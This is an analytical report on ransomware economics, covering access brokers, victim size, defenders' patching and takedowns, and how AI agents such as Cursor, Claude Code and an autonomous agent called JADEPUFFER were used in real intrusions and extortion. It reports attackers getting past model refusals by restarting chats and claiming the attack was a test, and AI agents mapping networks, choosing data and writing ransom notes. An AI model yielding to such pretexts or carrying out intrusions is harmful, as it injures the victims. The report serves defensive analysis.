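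The ransomware records set in 2026 are harder to explain by the supply of access for sale. ZeroFox logged at least 2,381 incidents in the third quarter, 14% more than in any earlier quarter, and 852 in October. At the start of the year, neither public listings nor private offers had shown a surge in access. Ransomware crews may have found more footholds themselves or made better use of those they had.

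Different firms' counts of ransomware victims don't always reach record highs at the same time. Check Point Research found 2,416 victims in the last quarter of 2025, while ZeroFox found 2,091. Check Point's count for early 2026 was 7.1% lower than a year earlier, but 5.3% higher without Cl0p's victims, so a single campaign can reverse the apparent trend.

Broker income is another possible sign that access drives attacks, but its timing is weaker evidence than it appears. Chainalysis says increases in this income typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and leak-site victims. However, 30 days is only the length of the period it tracked, and payments rose almost immediately.

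Most footholds bought on a given day could not have caused an immediate rise in ransom payments, because the buyer would first have to attack the company, make a demand and persuade the victim to pay. The payments could also lead to the purchases, since a crew that has just received a ransom has money to spend on access. Or criminals could both buy more access and collect more ransoms during busy periods.

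Even a real delay between purchases and attacks wouldn't prove that access was scarce. A crew short of labour would also buy a foothold shortly before using it, because access can disappear while the crew waits. Defenders could then use broker income to anticipate attacks, even if access wasn't what limited them.

### Small and large victims

Whether ransomware is limited by access or by what comes after it probably depends on the victim. Coveware divides extortion into cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. Victims of the targeted attacks face higher demands but pay less often. About 61% of Coveware's cases in the first quarter of 2026 involved organisations with between 11 and 1,000 employees. Coveware thinks affiliates get their best return from smaller companies, where an attack is cheap and payment is likely.

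Rapid7's *Ransomware Radar Report* (2024) counted twice as many victims among companies with annual revenues of around $5 million as among those with $30–50 million. This doesn't show that criminals prefer small companies, because there are many more of them, but it does mean that crews have plenty of small victims to choose from.

Sophos gives an idea of how much the size of the victim matters.

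| Victim's annual revenue | Median ransom paid |
|---|---|
| Under $50 million | $50,000 |
| $50–250 million | $305,000 |
| $250–500 million | $2,000,000 |
| $500 million–$1 billion | $500,000 |
| $1–5 billion | $1,290,000 |
| Over $5 billion | $5,700,000 |

*Each median rests on 39 to 127 payments.*

Suppose a crew has time to attack ten companies in the smallest group each month and 20% of them pay $50,000 each, so it earns $100,000 a month. Because the crew has no time for more attacks, another hundred footholds in similar companies would increase its earnings only if they let it choose better victims.

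Now suppose the crew gets into one company with revenue above $5 billion. Even if the attack takes the whole month and such companies pay only 10% of the time, the expected income is $570,000. If the crew could get into a second such company, it would have good reason to recruit more people. Access therefore limits what this crew can earn from very large companies, whereas its earnings from small ones are limited by its time and by how many of them pay.

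Criminals seem willing to pay much more for access to large organisations. The ransomware group Medusa offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom for access through the employee's work computer. On a ransom of $5.7 million, that would be $855,000, more than 1,000 times Chapman's average price for a foothold. Coveware had never thought Medusa needed such methods, and it takes the offer as a sign that basic security blocks cheaper ones at many large companies.

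Silent Ransom works even harder to get access. Its members phone law firms while posing as IT support, and some have walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. An AI tool that could reliably do this work would be worth far more to such a group than another thousand ordinary logins.

In October 2025, Coveware expected shrinking profits to push ransomware crews towards very large companies. In the second quarter of 2026, organisations with more than 10,000 employees made up 19.2% of its cases, but Coveware thought the overall pattern reflected crews' preference for attacks they could repeat at scale.

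A foothold's value depends on more than the size of the company. In Sophos's survey, companies with revenues of $250–500 million paid a median of $2 million, four times as much as those in the next group up. The survey covered only 83 payments from that group, so the difference may be due to chance. But if some medium-sized companies do combine weak defences with large payments, an ordinary foothold in one of them could be worth more than access to a much bigger company. A crew with many cheap footholds would then profit from knowing which of them were in such companies.

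## Can AI also do the work that follows access?

A crew with more footholds than it has time for would gain more from help inside the network than from another list of logins. AI could provide that help, since much of the work is typing commands, reading files and writing messages. But most stages of an attack also depend on decisions that AI can't make, because they belong to people the crew doesn't control.

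| Step | Labour that AI could supply | Decision that someone else makes |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading through the network | Mapping machines, trying passwords | Whether defenders notice and respond |
| Gaining administrator rights | Finding badly configured accounts, adapting tools | Whether defenders notice and respond |
| Finding valuable data | Reading and ranking files | Almost none |
| Making the demand | Researching the victim, writing the threat | Whether the victim takes it seriously |
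| Negotiating | Answering messages | Whether to pay, and how much |
| Laundering | Moving money between many addresses | Whether anyone will exchange it |

### A simulated company network

AISI tests the first two steps with a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

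Ten attempts are too few to be sure the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, is better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI also thinks the models would have done even better with a larger computing budget.

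The models started with access to the network, much like a crew that has just bought a foothold. But the networks were small and undefended, and AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems. It plans to add active defences to later tests.

Even a modest defence could greatly reduce a model's success rate over 32 steps. To finish 60% of attempts, a model has to get through each step about 98.4% of the time, if all the steps are equally hard. If defenders also had a 5% chance at every step of noticing the intruder and ending the attack, the success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. A crew with cheap footholds might accept that, because it would still take over roughly one network for every nine footholds, which would cost about $4,000 in total at Darkweb IQ's latest average price.

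### Aurora's agents in real networks

The ransomware group Aurora (also spelled Aur0ra) used AI agents for the same steps against real companies. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes records that Sophos recovered from Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The operators gave the agents VPN logins, targets and objectives. The agents then mapped the networks, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little human input. They gained control of the domain in some networks, and three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site. People still broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware.

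The agent looks less impressive in chat logs that the security firm Gambit studied, which came from a server Aurora had left exposed. Most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt, and some tasks never succeeded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Gambit's Eyal Sela still told Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, that the agent probably made the attackers 30% to 50% faster. That is an expert's guess, since nobody timed the same attackers without AI.

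Newer models would probably help more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the agent in Gambit's logs. AISI estimates that Sonnet 4.5, with a limited computing budget, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. With the same budget, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which would each take an expert eight hours or more.

Faster work inside the network doesn't raise the number of attacks by the same proportion. Suppose a crew spends 60% of its hours on this work and the rest on breaking in, negotiating and moving money. If AI halved the time spent inside networks, the crew could carry out 43% more attacks. If AI did all of that work, the crew could carry out at most 2.5 times as many attacks as it does now, because its other tasks would still take as long as before.

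CloudSEK (2026) examined the files of one Aurora affiliate, who compromised more than 20 organisations between April and July 2026. The affiliate got domain-level or interactive access at 17 of them, but only four later appeared on the leak site. Some of the others may have paid before Aurora named them. It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. CloudSEK describes active use of Cursor only in the affiliate's final weeks, although the chat logs that Satter reviewed date from April and May.

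In these cases, the time between the recorded access and the listing on the leak site ranged from about two weeks to a couple of months. The attackers presumably spent part of that time waiting for the victim to answer, and a faster agent wouldn't shorten that wait.

### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one or more attackers used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations, according to Live Science. Gambit recovered material from the attackers' servers and counted 5,317 commands that AI had executed. Check Point, citing Gambit, says a single operator ran the campaign, while Live Science describes a small group.

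One person could have typed that many commands in about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. That assumes 40 commands an hour, which CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers gives as the upper limit for someone typing by hand. AI probably helped more by working out what to type than by typing it faster. Nine agencies run many different systems, and an attacker without AI would have needed either broad expertise or a long time to study them.

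AI models may also refuse to help, but their refusals have rarely stopped an attacker for long. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts. Aurora's operators got past most refusals by starting a new conversation and insisting that the attack was a test.

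### Choosing what to steal

Once a crew can open a victim's files, it can read them without anyone's agreement. Finding the valuable ones therefore takes little besides labour, and AI is well suited to that work.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an attacker who used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. Gambit thinks, with medium confidence, that the attacker was working with The Gentlemen's ransomware. At one company, the attacker asked Claude which databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. It then prepared compressed copies of two databases, and the attacker took one.

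Claude also made a mistake that could have exposed the attack. At an Australian energy utility, it tried to change the firewall's settings, and the firewall became unreachable. An outage like that could lead an engineer to investigate and find the intruder.

DragonForce runs a service that searches stolen data, which suggests that crews already find this work worth paying for. If AI makes it cheaper, they can afford to search smaller victims' files too. But a crew that finds the most damaging document still has to persuade the victim to pay to keep it private, and victims of pure data theft pay least often.

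### Demands and negotiation

AI can use stolen files to set the ransom. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described an attacker who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker let Claude decide which data to take. Claude also analysed victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic didn't say what the victims paid.

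Criminals have also tried to automate negotiations with victims. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the defunct ransomware group Global advertised AI chatbots to its affiliates as a way to put more pressure on victims. This advertising isn't evidence that the chatbots negotiated well.

Even a good negotiation chatbot would save a large ransomware group little labour. The leaked LockBit panel contained about 4,400 negotiation messages from five months, or roughly 29 a day across all its affiliates, which a few people could have written. A chatbot would help more if it persuaded more victims to pay, or to pay more, but nobody seems to have published a comparison between chatbots and human negotiators.

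AI can write threatening letters, but some forms of pressure, such as entering a victim's premises, still need people. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey by a company that sells protection for Windows login systems, 57% of respondents had received threatening texts, letters or packages. Among ransomware victims, 19% reported that attackers had physically entered their premises.

### What victims know about AI

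The claim that most ransomware attacks now involve AI often comes from the same survey, in which 84% of victims said their attackers had used it. This is weak evidence about the work that follows access, because victims can see that someone logged in and ran commands but usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent chose them. Researchers learned how Aurora used its agents from the attackers' chat logs, which victims rarely see.

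"Used AI" can also cover anything from polishing one phishing email with a chatbot to having agents take over the whole network. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. The explanation given was more convincing phishing, impersonation and credential theft, which mainly help attackers get in.

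Both companies sell security products and benefit if customers worry about AI. Even if the 84% were accurate, it wouldn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, or whether AI made the victims more likely to pay.

### JADEPUFFER

The most complete attack by an AI agent so far failed as extortion. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security firm Sysdig considers the first extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched the machine for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate database server. When a login failed, it found and fixed the cause within 31 seconds. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand.

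Paying the ransom would not have restored the data, because the agent's code displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere. According to the code, the agent had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Sysdig couldn't confirm this. The Bitcoin address in the demand is a standard example from developer documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data, and any ransom would then have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so the attacker might control it.

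Sysdig's evidence that a model chose the individual steps is strong, because the attack involved more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose. Its evidence that no person helped is weaker, because the operator may have supplied the administrator's password that the agent used for the database server. Clark doesn't know where that password came from. The first machine, which ran Langflow, was also probably a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for the agent to read. If so, nobody was trying to remove the agent from it.

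The lost key was a technical mistake that the operator soon fixed. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the same operator returned to the same machine later in July with purpose-built ransomware that stored the key in a form the attacker could unlock. It was designed to encrypt trained AI models, among other files, and Clark estimates that rebuilding such a model costs $75,000 to $500,000. A victim without a backup might well pay to avoid that cost. But Sysdig saw no stolen data and no leak site, so a victim with a good backup could ignore the demand.

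Clark concludes that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run ransomware. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* predicts that such agents will reshape the work of affiliates within six to 12 months. The technical steps support both views, but these cases don't show that agents can make money. The first attack could not have given a paying victim anything in return, and the agents in the ARTEX cryptocurrency operation earned nothing.

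### Do refusal, sanctions and cash-out still limit the crew?

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still argue that ransomware won't grow much, because victims can refuse to pay, sanctions can forbid them to, and criminals have to turn the ransom into money they can spend. AI doesn't directly change any of these limits.

However, victims who refuse to pay reduce what a crew earns per attack without limiting how many attacks it can carry out. If AI let a crew attack twice as many companies and the same share of them paid the same amounts, its income would double. Refusals would cancel that gain only if the share of victims who paid fell by half. The additional victims might well pay less often, as the 2025 figures suggest, but a crew whose labour costs almost nothing could keep attacking companies that rarely pay.

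Sanctions are a firmer limit, because they can stop a victim who wants to pay. In November 2020, the ransomware group DarkSide promised not to store stolen data in Iran or any other region under US sanctions. Arete explains that victims would otherwise have been unable to pay. A group can try to hide a connection with a sanctioned country or person, as Evil Corp may have done by renting other groups' ransomware, but it doesn't need AI for that. Recorded Future (2025) describes Western countries as moving towards bans on ransom payments, which would go further than sanctions.

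Cashing out also depends partly on people. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, followed two confirmed payments from Aurora victims and two probable ones. Most of the money went through two main clusters of addresses to a few cash-out points. Software can move money between addresses without AI, but someone has to exchange it at the end. Pressure on a few cash-out points could therefore affect many crews. Still, criminals laundered larger sums in 2023, so this limit is unlikely to stop moderate growth.

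Criminals also have to deal with one another. The Aurora payments were split at four different ratios, from 21/79 to 46/54, and CloudSEK learned from its own contacts that affiliates negotiate their share for each victim. Recorded Future reports that affiliates complain of scams and impersonation, and that ransomware groups now vet newcomers more strictly. Someone with a capable agent and no reputation might therefore struggle to join an established group. But an operator whose agent can write the ransomware and reply to the victim has less need of a group.

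### Making money without a willing victim

Selling stolen data doesn't depend on the victim agreeing to pay, but the thief has to find a buyer. The South Korean gang that used ARTEX took about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, an average of roughly 91,000 each. To match the $102,500 in ransom that crews collected per claimed victim in 2025, the gang would have to earn about $1.12 per record. Payment card details might sell for that much, but a list of names and telephone numbers probably wouldn't.

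When a theft is very large, the data can be worth selling even at a very low price per record. The 195 million identities and tax records from Mexico would need to sell for only about a twentieth of a cent each to bring in the same amount. Government agencies may also be unable or unwilling to pay a ransom, which makes a sale more attractive. The thief can sell the same data several times, but the price is likely to fall as copies spread.

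Working passwords and keys are easier to sell because a buyer can use them at once. Help Net Security describes Zerofot, an operation that used AI coding tools to build a scanner for passwords and keys left exposed online. The scanner collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 machines in about seven weeks. They would be worth about $30,000 at $10.23 each, IBM's average price for stolen cloud credentials in 2024. That is around $17 per machine, so the method pays only in bulk, which an automated scanner makes possible.

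Other criminals use the machines themselves. RAGE, an attack tool that its developer appears to have written largely with AI, breaks into exposed servers and installs software that mines cryptocurrency. The mining earns money until the server's owner notices, and the criminal doesn't have to find a buyer or collect a ransom.

Payment fraud can bring in far more per victim, because a company that thinks it is paying a genuine invoice has no reason to refuse. An agent could search a stolen mailbox for upcoming payments and write a convincing request to change the bank details. But the money would go to a bank account, so the criminal would again need money mules.

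## Can defenders remove footholds as fast as AI finds them?

Even if AI finds twice as many footholds, criminals won't have twice as many to choose from if defenders also remove them twice as fast. The number of working footholds at any moment depends on how many appear each day and how long each one lasts:

stock = inflow per day × average life in days

If criminals gain 100 footholds a day and a foothold lasts 20 days on average, they hold 2,000 at any time. If AI doubles the inflow to 200 a day and defenders halve the average life to 10 days, criminals still hold 2,000. This calculation assumes that the inflow and average life have been steady for a while. After a sudden change, the total would take several weeks to settle.

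Brokers can supply more attacks even if the stock of working footholds stays the same. Suppose a broker needs five days to sell a foothold, and each foothold has the same chance of disappearing every day. If footholds last 20 days on average, 78 of every 100 new ones still work when the buyer gets them. If they last 10 days, 61 do. Now suppose the inflow doubles from 100 to 200 new footholds a day, and defenders keep the stock level by cutting the average life from 20 days to 10. The broker then delivers 121 working footholds a day, up from 78. Without the faster removal it would have delivered 156, so defenders have offset less than half of the increase in supply.

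### How long footholds last

The closest published measure of how fast defenders remove footholds is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Much of the increase came from espionage and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Those cases had a median of 122 days, so the increase doesn't show that criminals' footholds are lasting longer.

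If footholds disappear at a constant rate, a median lifetime of 14 days means an average of about 20. The average can be much higher if a few last very long. For example, if nine footholds last 14 days and one lasts 400, the median is still 14 days but the average is about 53. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network appliances, in place for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how the break-in happened.

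Intruders can also make footholds last longer. Ontinue, a firm that monitors its clients' systems for attacks, reported in its *1H 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that footholds lasted a median of 21 days in intrusions where the attacker often tampered with logging settings or the rules for who may sign in. Ontinue also found that changing a password may not remove the intruder. In roughly 20% of its live incidents, attackers reused stolen refresh tokens, which renew a login without the password, even after the victim had reset the password, according to Channel Insider's *Ontinue Threat Report Reveals 4,000 Ransomware Breaches in H1*.

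Dwell time, the time from break-in to discovery, is an imperfect measure of how long a foothold lasts. It covers only break-ins that somebody found and investigated, and it stops at discovery even if the foothold hasn't been removed. In ransomware attacks, the victim usually discovers the break-in because the crew leaves a ransom demand. A stolen password that nobody has used yet has no dwell time, although a broker may have had it for months.

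### What the 22-second hand-off changes

Mandiant's median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, but this barely changes how many footholds survive until the hand-off. With an average life of 20 days, about 98% would have survived eight hours.

The change matters more to defenders who respond quickly. In 2022, a defender who investigated a minor malware alert within a few hours could often have removed the first group before the second arrived. In 2025, the second group's tools were usually in place before anyone could read the alert. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a second intrusion.

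Google Cloud (2026) goes further and says the 22-second hand-off makes human-speed triage obsolete. It describes the hand-off as one from a broker to a ransomware operator, but Mandiant's median covers hand-offs to any second group, and many of those had nothing to do with ransomware. A 22-second hand-off also doesn't mean that ransomware follows 22 seconds later. In Mandiant's RansomHub case, the second group didn't start work for about 45 minutes, and it still had most of the attack to carry out. A person can interrupt that work, and software that automatically isolates infected machines can act even sooner.

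Defenders have become somewhat better at noticing intruders. Organisations found the first evidence of a break-in themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% the year before. In the rest, they learned of it from someone else, such as the police or the attacker.

### Three days to patch

Patching reduces the inflow of new footholds, but owners are slow to do it. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon findings reported in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of products, so those for firewalls and VPN gateways could be better or worse.

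In 2026, several governments responded with shorter deadlines for fixing flaws. On 10 June, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that keeps the catalogue, issued a directive to federal agencies that says AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation (CISA, 2026). The deadline depends on four questions: whether the device is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, published its own deadlines in *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026).

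The table shows how they apply to a critical flaw that gives an attacker full control of an internet-facing device.

| | Attackers already exploit it | No known exploitation | Binding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2026 | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days if the attack can be automated, otherwise 14 | US federal civilian agencies |
| CERT-In, 2026 | 12 hours where feasible | 1 day | Nobody |

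In 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested installing routine updates to internet-facing systems within five days, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

CISA intends agencies to meet its deadlines by postponing less urgent work. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

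In the earlier example of 10,000 vulnerable firewalls, cutting the average patching time from 30 days to three would leave an attacker who started after 14 days with only 94 vulnerable firewalls instead of 6,271. An attacker who started after one day would still find 7,165 instead of 9,672. Three-day patching would therefore remove almost all of a slow attacker's targets but only about a quarter of a fast attacker's. It would not stop attacks that begin before a patch exists.

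Against fast attackers, checking for intruders may matter more than the patching deadline, because it can remove footholds that a patch leaves in place. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, CISA recommends that agencies identify affected systems within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, and collect evidence and patch within 24 hours. They should spend the second day looking for unauthorised access and hidden ways back in, and finish a report by the end of the third.

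CISA's directive probably has little direct effect on the broker market, because it covers only US federal systems and most ransomware victims are companies. Agencies had until early December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so ransomware counts for most of that year can't show their effect. But the directive's requirements could spread through suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory from 7 December.

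### Phishing-resistant login

Phishing-resistant login, such as a security key, reduces the inflow of new footholds, but much less if only some employees use it. Suppose, as in the earlier phishing example, that an attacker's tool gets past an ordinary second factor 60% of the time and a phishing-resistant one 1% of the time. If half the staff use phishing-resistant login, 30.5% of attempts succeed. If 90% use it, 6.9% succeed, almost seven times the rate when everyone does.

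Even that may be optimistic, because an attacker can look for the accounts that lack protection. Sophos found such gaps in VPNs, firewall consoles and older applications. Brokers can sell access to these systems, and the older ones may not support security keys.

Criminals can also avoid the protected login. Mandiant describes callers who persuade help desks to reset a user's second factor. Stolen session tokens and device code phishing can get around a security key. Phishing-resistant login would therefore not eliminate these criminals' share of the inflow, because some would switch to other methods.

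### Lumma after the takedown

Police takedowns provide a rough natural experiment on the supply of stolen logins. Lumma, also called LummaC2, was one of the most widely used infostealers, and criminals rented it from its developers. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies in several countries took down 2,300 of its web domains and seized its control panel, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. If stolen logins were hard to replace, the takedown should have reduced the supply for a long time.

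Lumma recovered quickly from the takedown. The security company Trend Micro saw Lumma target only slightly fewer of its customers' accounts in May, and the number returned to its usual level during June and July. The intelligence firm KELA saw monthly infections fall at the time of the takedown. But Lumma's operators regained access within days to servers that the authorities had wiped twice, according to TechNadu's *Top Threats in 2025*.

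A brief takedown has little effect on the stock of footholds because older ones keep working and new ones soon arrive. If the inflow halved for two weeks and footholds lasted 20 days on average, the stock would fall by about a quarter. Two weeks after the inflow recovered, the stock would be only an eighth below its old level.

Exposing the people behind Lumma seems to have hurt it more. In the autumn of 2025, someone published the identities of its alleged core members, and Trend Micro reports that Lumma's activity then fell markedly. Many customers moved to the rival infostealers Vidar and StealC. Recorded Future (2025) found that several of Lumma's affiliates already ran more than one infostealer, partly to limit the damage from police action, so some customers had little to learn when they switched.

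Flashpoint's totals are consistent with a modest dip across all infostealers. It counted 1.8 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2025, according to Security Management's *1.8 Billion Credentials Stolen in the First Half of 2025* (2025). Its total for the whole year was 3.3 billion, which leaves 1.5 billion for the second half. It then counted 1.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the later totals explicitly include cookies and other records as well as passwords.

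In its report on the second half of 2025, Ontinue (2026) says that listings of stolen credentials tied to Lumma rose by 72%. Lumma's activity could still have declined, because a listing can appear long after the infection that produced it. Sellers may have been offering old logs, or the same logs several times. The rise is therefore good evidence that the takedown didn't empty the market, but weak evidence that Lumma was infecting more machines than before.

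In the same month, Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, hit malware loaders, the small programs that criminals use to install other malware. Loaders matter more directly to brokers than infostealers do, because a loader on a company's machine is already a way in. Any change after May 2025 could therefore be due to either operation.

Neither operation seems to have caused a lasting shortage of access. Darkweb IQ's count of private offers peaked the following month, in June 2025, although some of those footholds must date from before the operations. Ransomware didn't decline for long either. Check Point Research counted about 2,280 victims in the first quarter of 2025 and 2,416 in the last, even though Cl0p's mass theft had inflated the earlier figure. Ontinue reported about 4,000 claimed breaches in the first half and more than 7,000 for the year. Those figures are consistent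 with a fall in the second half but are too rough to establish one.

The most likely explanation is that infostealers and loaders are easy to replace. The criminals who spread the malware keep their methods and customers, and only need to rent another program. AI could make replacement even easier by helping developers write new malware, though the recovery in 2025 didn't depend on AI. If replacements arrive within weeks, cutting off one tool can't offset a permanent increase in the number of new footholds. Catching the people who run these services might do more, but Lumma's customers found alternatives even then.

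### Finding flaws before criminals do

Defenders can use AI to look for the same weaknesses, and for a while they had better models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*, software makers used models including Mythos Preview to fix their products while the public had no access to them. That advantage had narrowed by the autumn, when a downloadable model could turn some Firefox patches into working exploits.

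Finding a flaw doesn't protect a device until its owner installs the patch, and attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw. The NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations will have to install across all their systems. If owners are already fixing a smaller share of exploited flaws than a year ago, more discoveries could leave them further behind. Automatic updates would help, and the NCSC recommends them where possible, but a bad update to a firewall can cut a company off from the internet.

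A British government programme shows that organisations fix problems faster when someone points them out. It scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness, tells the right person how to fix each one and follows up. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reports that the median fix time for flaws in domain name records fell from 50 days to 8. Attackers can use these flaws to send visitors to a fake website, but usually not to get into an internal network. For other weaknesses, the median fell by about 40%, from 53 days to 32.

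Those times start when the organisation receives the alert. Better AI scanners could send the alert sooner, but they wouldn't shorten the 32 days that followed it. To shorten those, the organisation would need AI to help test and install the fixes, or more staff.

Organisations with old equipment gain the least from better scanning, because a scanner may find flaws in a device that its maker no longer patches. The UK NCSC advises replacing such devices or bringing them back into support, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It also makes exceptions for safety-critical systems, where an untested update could be dangerous.

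Small companies are also poorly equipped to remove footholds quickly. The NCSC tells organisations of every size to prepare for the patch wave, according to Computer Weekly, but a business without security staff can't fix a firewall within 12 hours or search it for intruders over the next two days. Coveware's cases suggest that such businesses are already among ransomware crews' main targets. If large organisations use AI to remove footholds sooner and small ones don't, a growing share of the remaining footholds will be in small companies.

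### When listings stop warning victims

Public listings sometimes help defenders remove footholds sooner. A researcher who reads a listing may be able to identify the company from its country, industry and revenue, and warn it before a buyer attacks. But Mandiant sees more access suppliers working directly with a second group instead of selling on underground markets, and those hand-offs don't produce listings.

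Sellers of stolen logins have also become harder to watch. After the takedown, Lumma's operators moved from public forums to less visible channels, according to Anvilogic's *Lumma Stealer Returns with Active Campaigns Despite Disruption*. So after police action, criminals' supply of stolen logins can recover before defenders' view of the sellers does.

Researchers couldn't have warned most ransomware victims from public listings, though. ZeroFox saw about 620 listings in the first quarter of 2025, when Check Point Research counted about 2,280 ransomware victims. If every listing had led to one of those attacks and researchers had identified every company in time, they could have warned 27% of the victims. A year later, with 370 listings and 2,122 victims, the maximum was 17%. The real shares must be far lower, because many listings never lead to ransomware and most don't name the company.

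Firms such as Darkweb IQ can still see some private offers and may be able to warn the companies whose access is for sale. When one group's malware installs another's within seconds, there is no offer to find, and the only warning may be a malware alert on the victim's machine.

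## What would a flood of footholds do to prices and ransomware volume?

If AI finds footholds faster than defenders can remove them, the effect on ransomware volume depends on whether crews have time to use them and whether the attacks are profitable.

The simplest model treats the number of attacks each month as the smaller of two quantities:

attacks = min(usable footholds, monetization capacity)

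An attack here means any attempt to extort a company through a foothold, successful or not. There is also a limit to what a crew will pay for the foothold:

highest price = expected share of the ransom − labour − risk

Risk stands for whatever the crew wants in return for the chance of arrest and of losing its money.

### Ten times the supply

Suppose crews together can carry out 1,000 attacks a month, and the supply of usable footholds grows tenfold.

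| Footholds before | Footholds after | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A tenfold increase in footholds raises attacks tenfold only if crews start with the capacity to use at least ten times as many footholds as they have. Suppose crews have time for 1,000 attacks. If they start with 400 footholds, attacks can rise to only 2.5 times their original number. If they start with 2,000, they already have twice as many as they can use, and the new ones go unused.

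Prices also depend on whether footholds or crews are scarcer. When footholds are scarce, crews bid against each other until an attack would no longer be profitable at a higher price. When there are more footholds than crews can use, brokers undercut each other until the price approaches the cost of obtaining and selling one more. That cost could be low. In the earlier phishing example, messages cost $40 per foothold, and Vapor Panda may have spent only $39 to $83 in model fees on each organisation it broke into with ARTEX.

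A flood could therefore hurt brokers even while ransomware grows. In the case that starts with 400 footholds, suppose the price falls from $668 (the limit calculated below) to $100. Brokers' monthly revenue would fall from about $267,000 for 400 footholds to $100,000 for 1,000. Some brokers would quit, so a glut can last only if the rest can supply footholds very cheaply.

### What a foothold is worth to a buyer

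The next example estimates what an affiliate could expect to earn from one foothold. The payment rate and payment amount come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, and the other values are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 20% | Assumed |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 28% | Chainalysis, 2025 |
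| Payment | $59,556 | Chainalysis's median, 2025 |
| Affiliate's share | 80% | Assumed |
| Labour per foothold | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Risk | $0 | Left out for simplicity |

The expected income is 0.20 × 0.28 × $59,556 × 0.80, or about $2,668. After labour, $668 is left to pay for access. The affiliate would lose $759 on each foothold at Darkweb IQ's average price for early 2023, $1,427, but gain $229 at the early 2026 price of $439. At Chapman's 2025 average of $671, the affiliate would almost exactly break even, but that is a coincidence, since several inputs are guesses.

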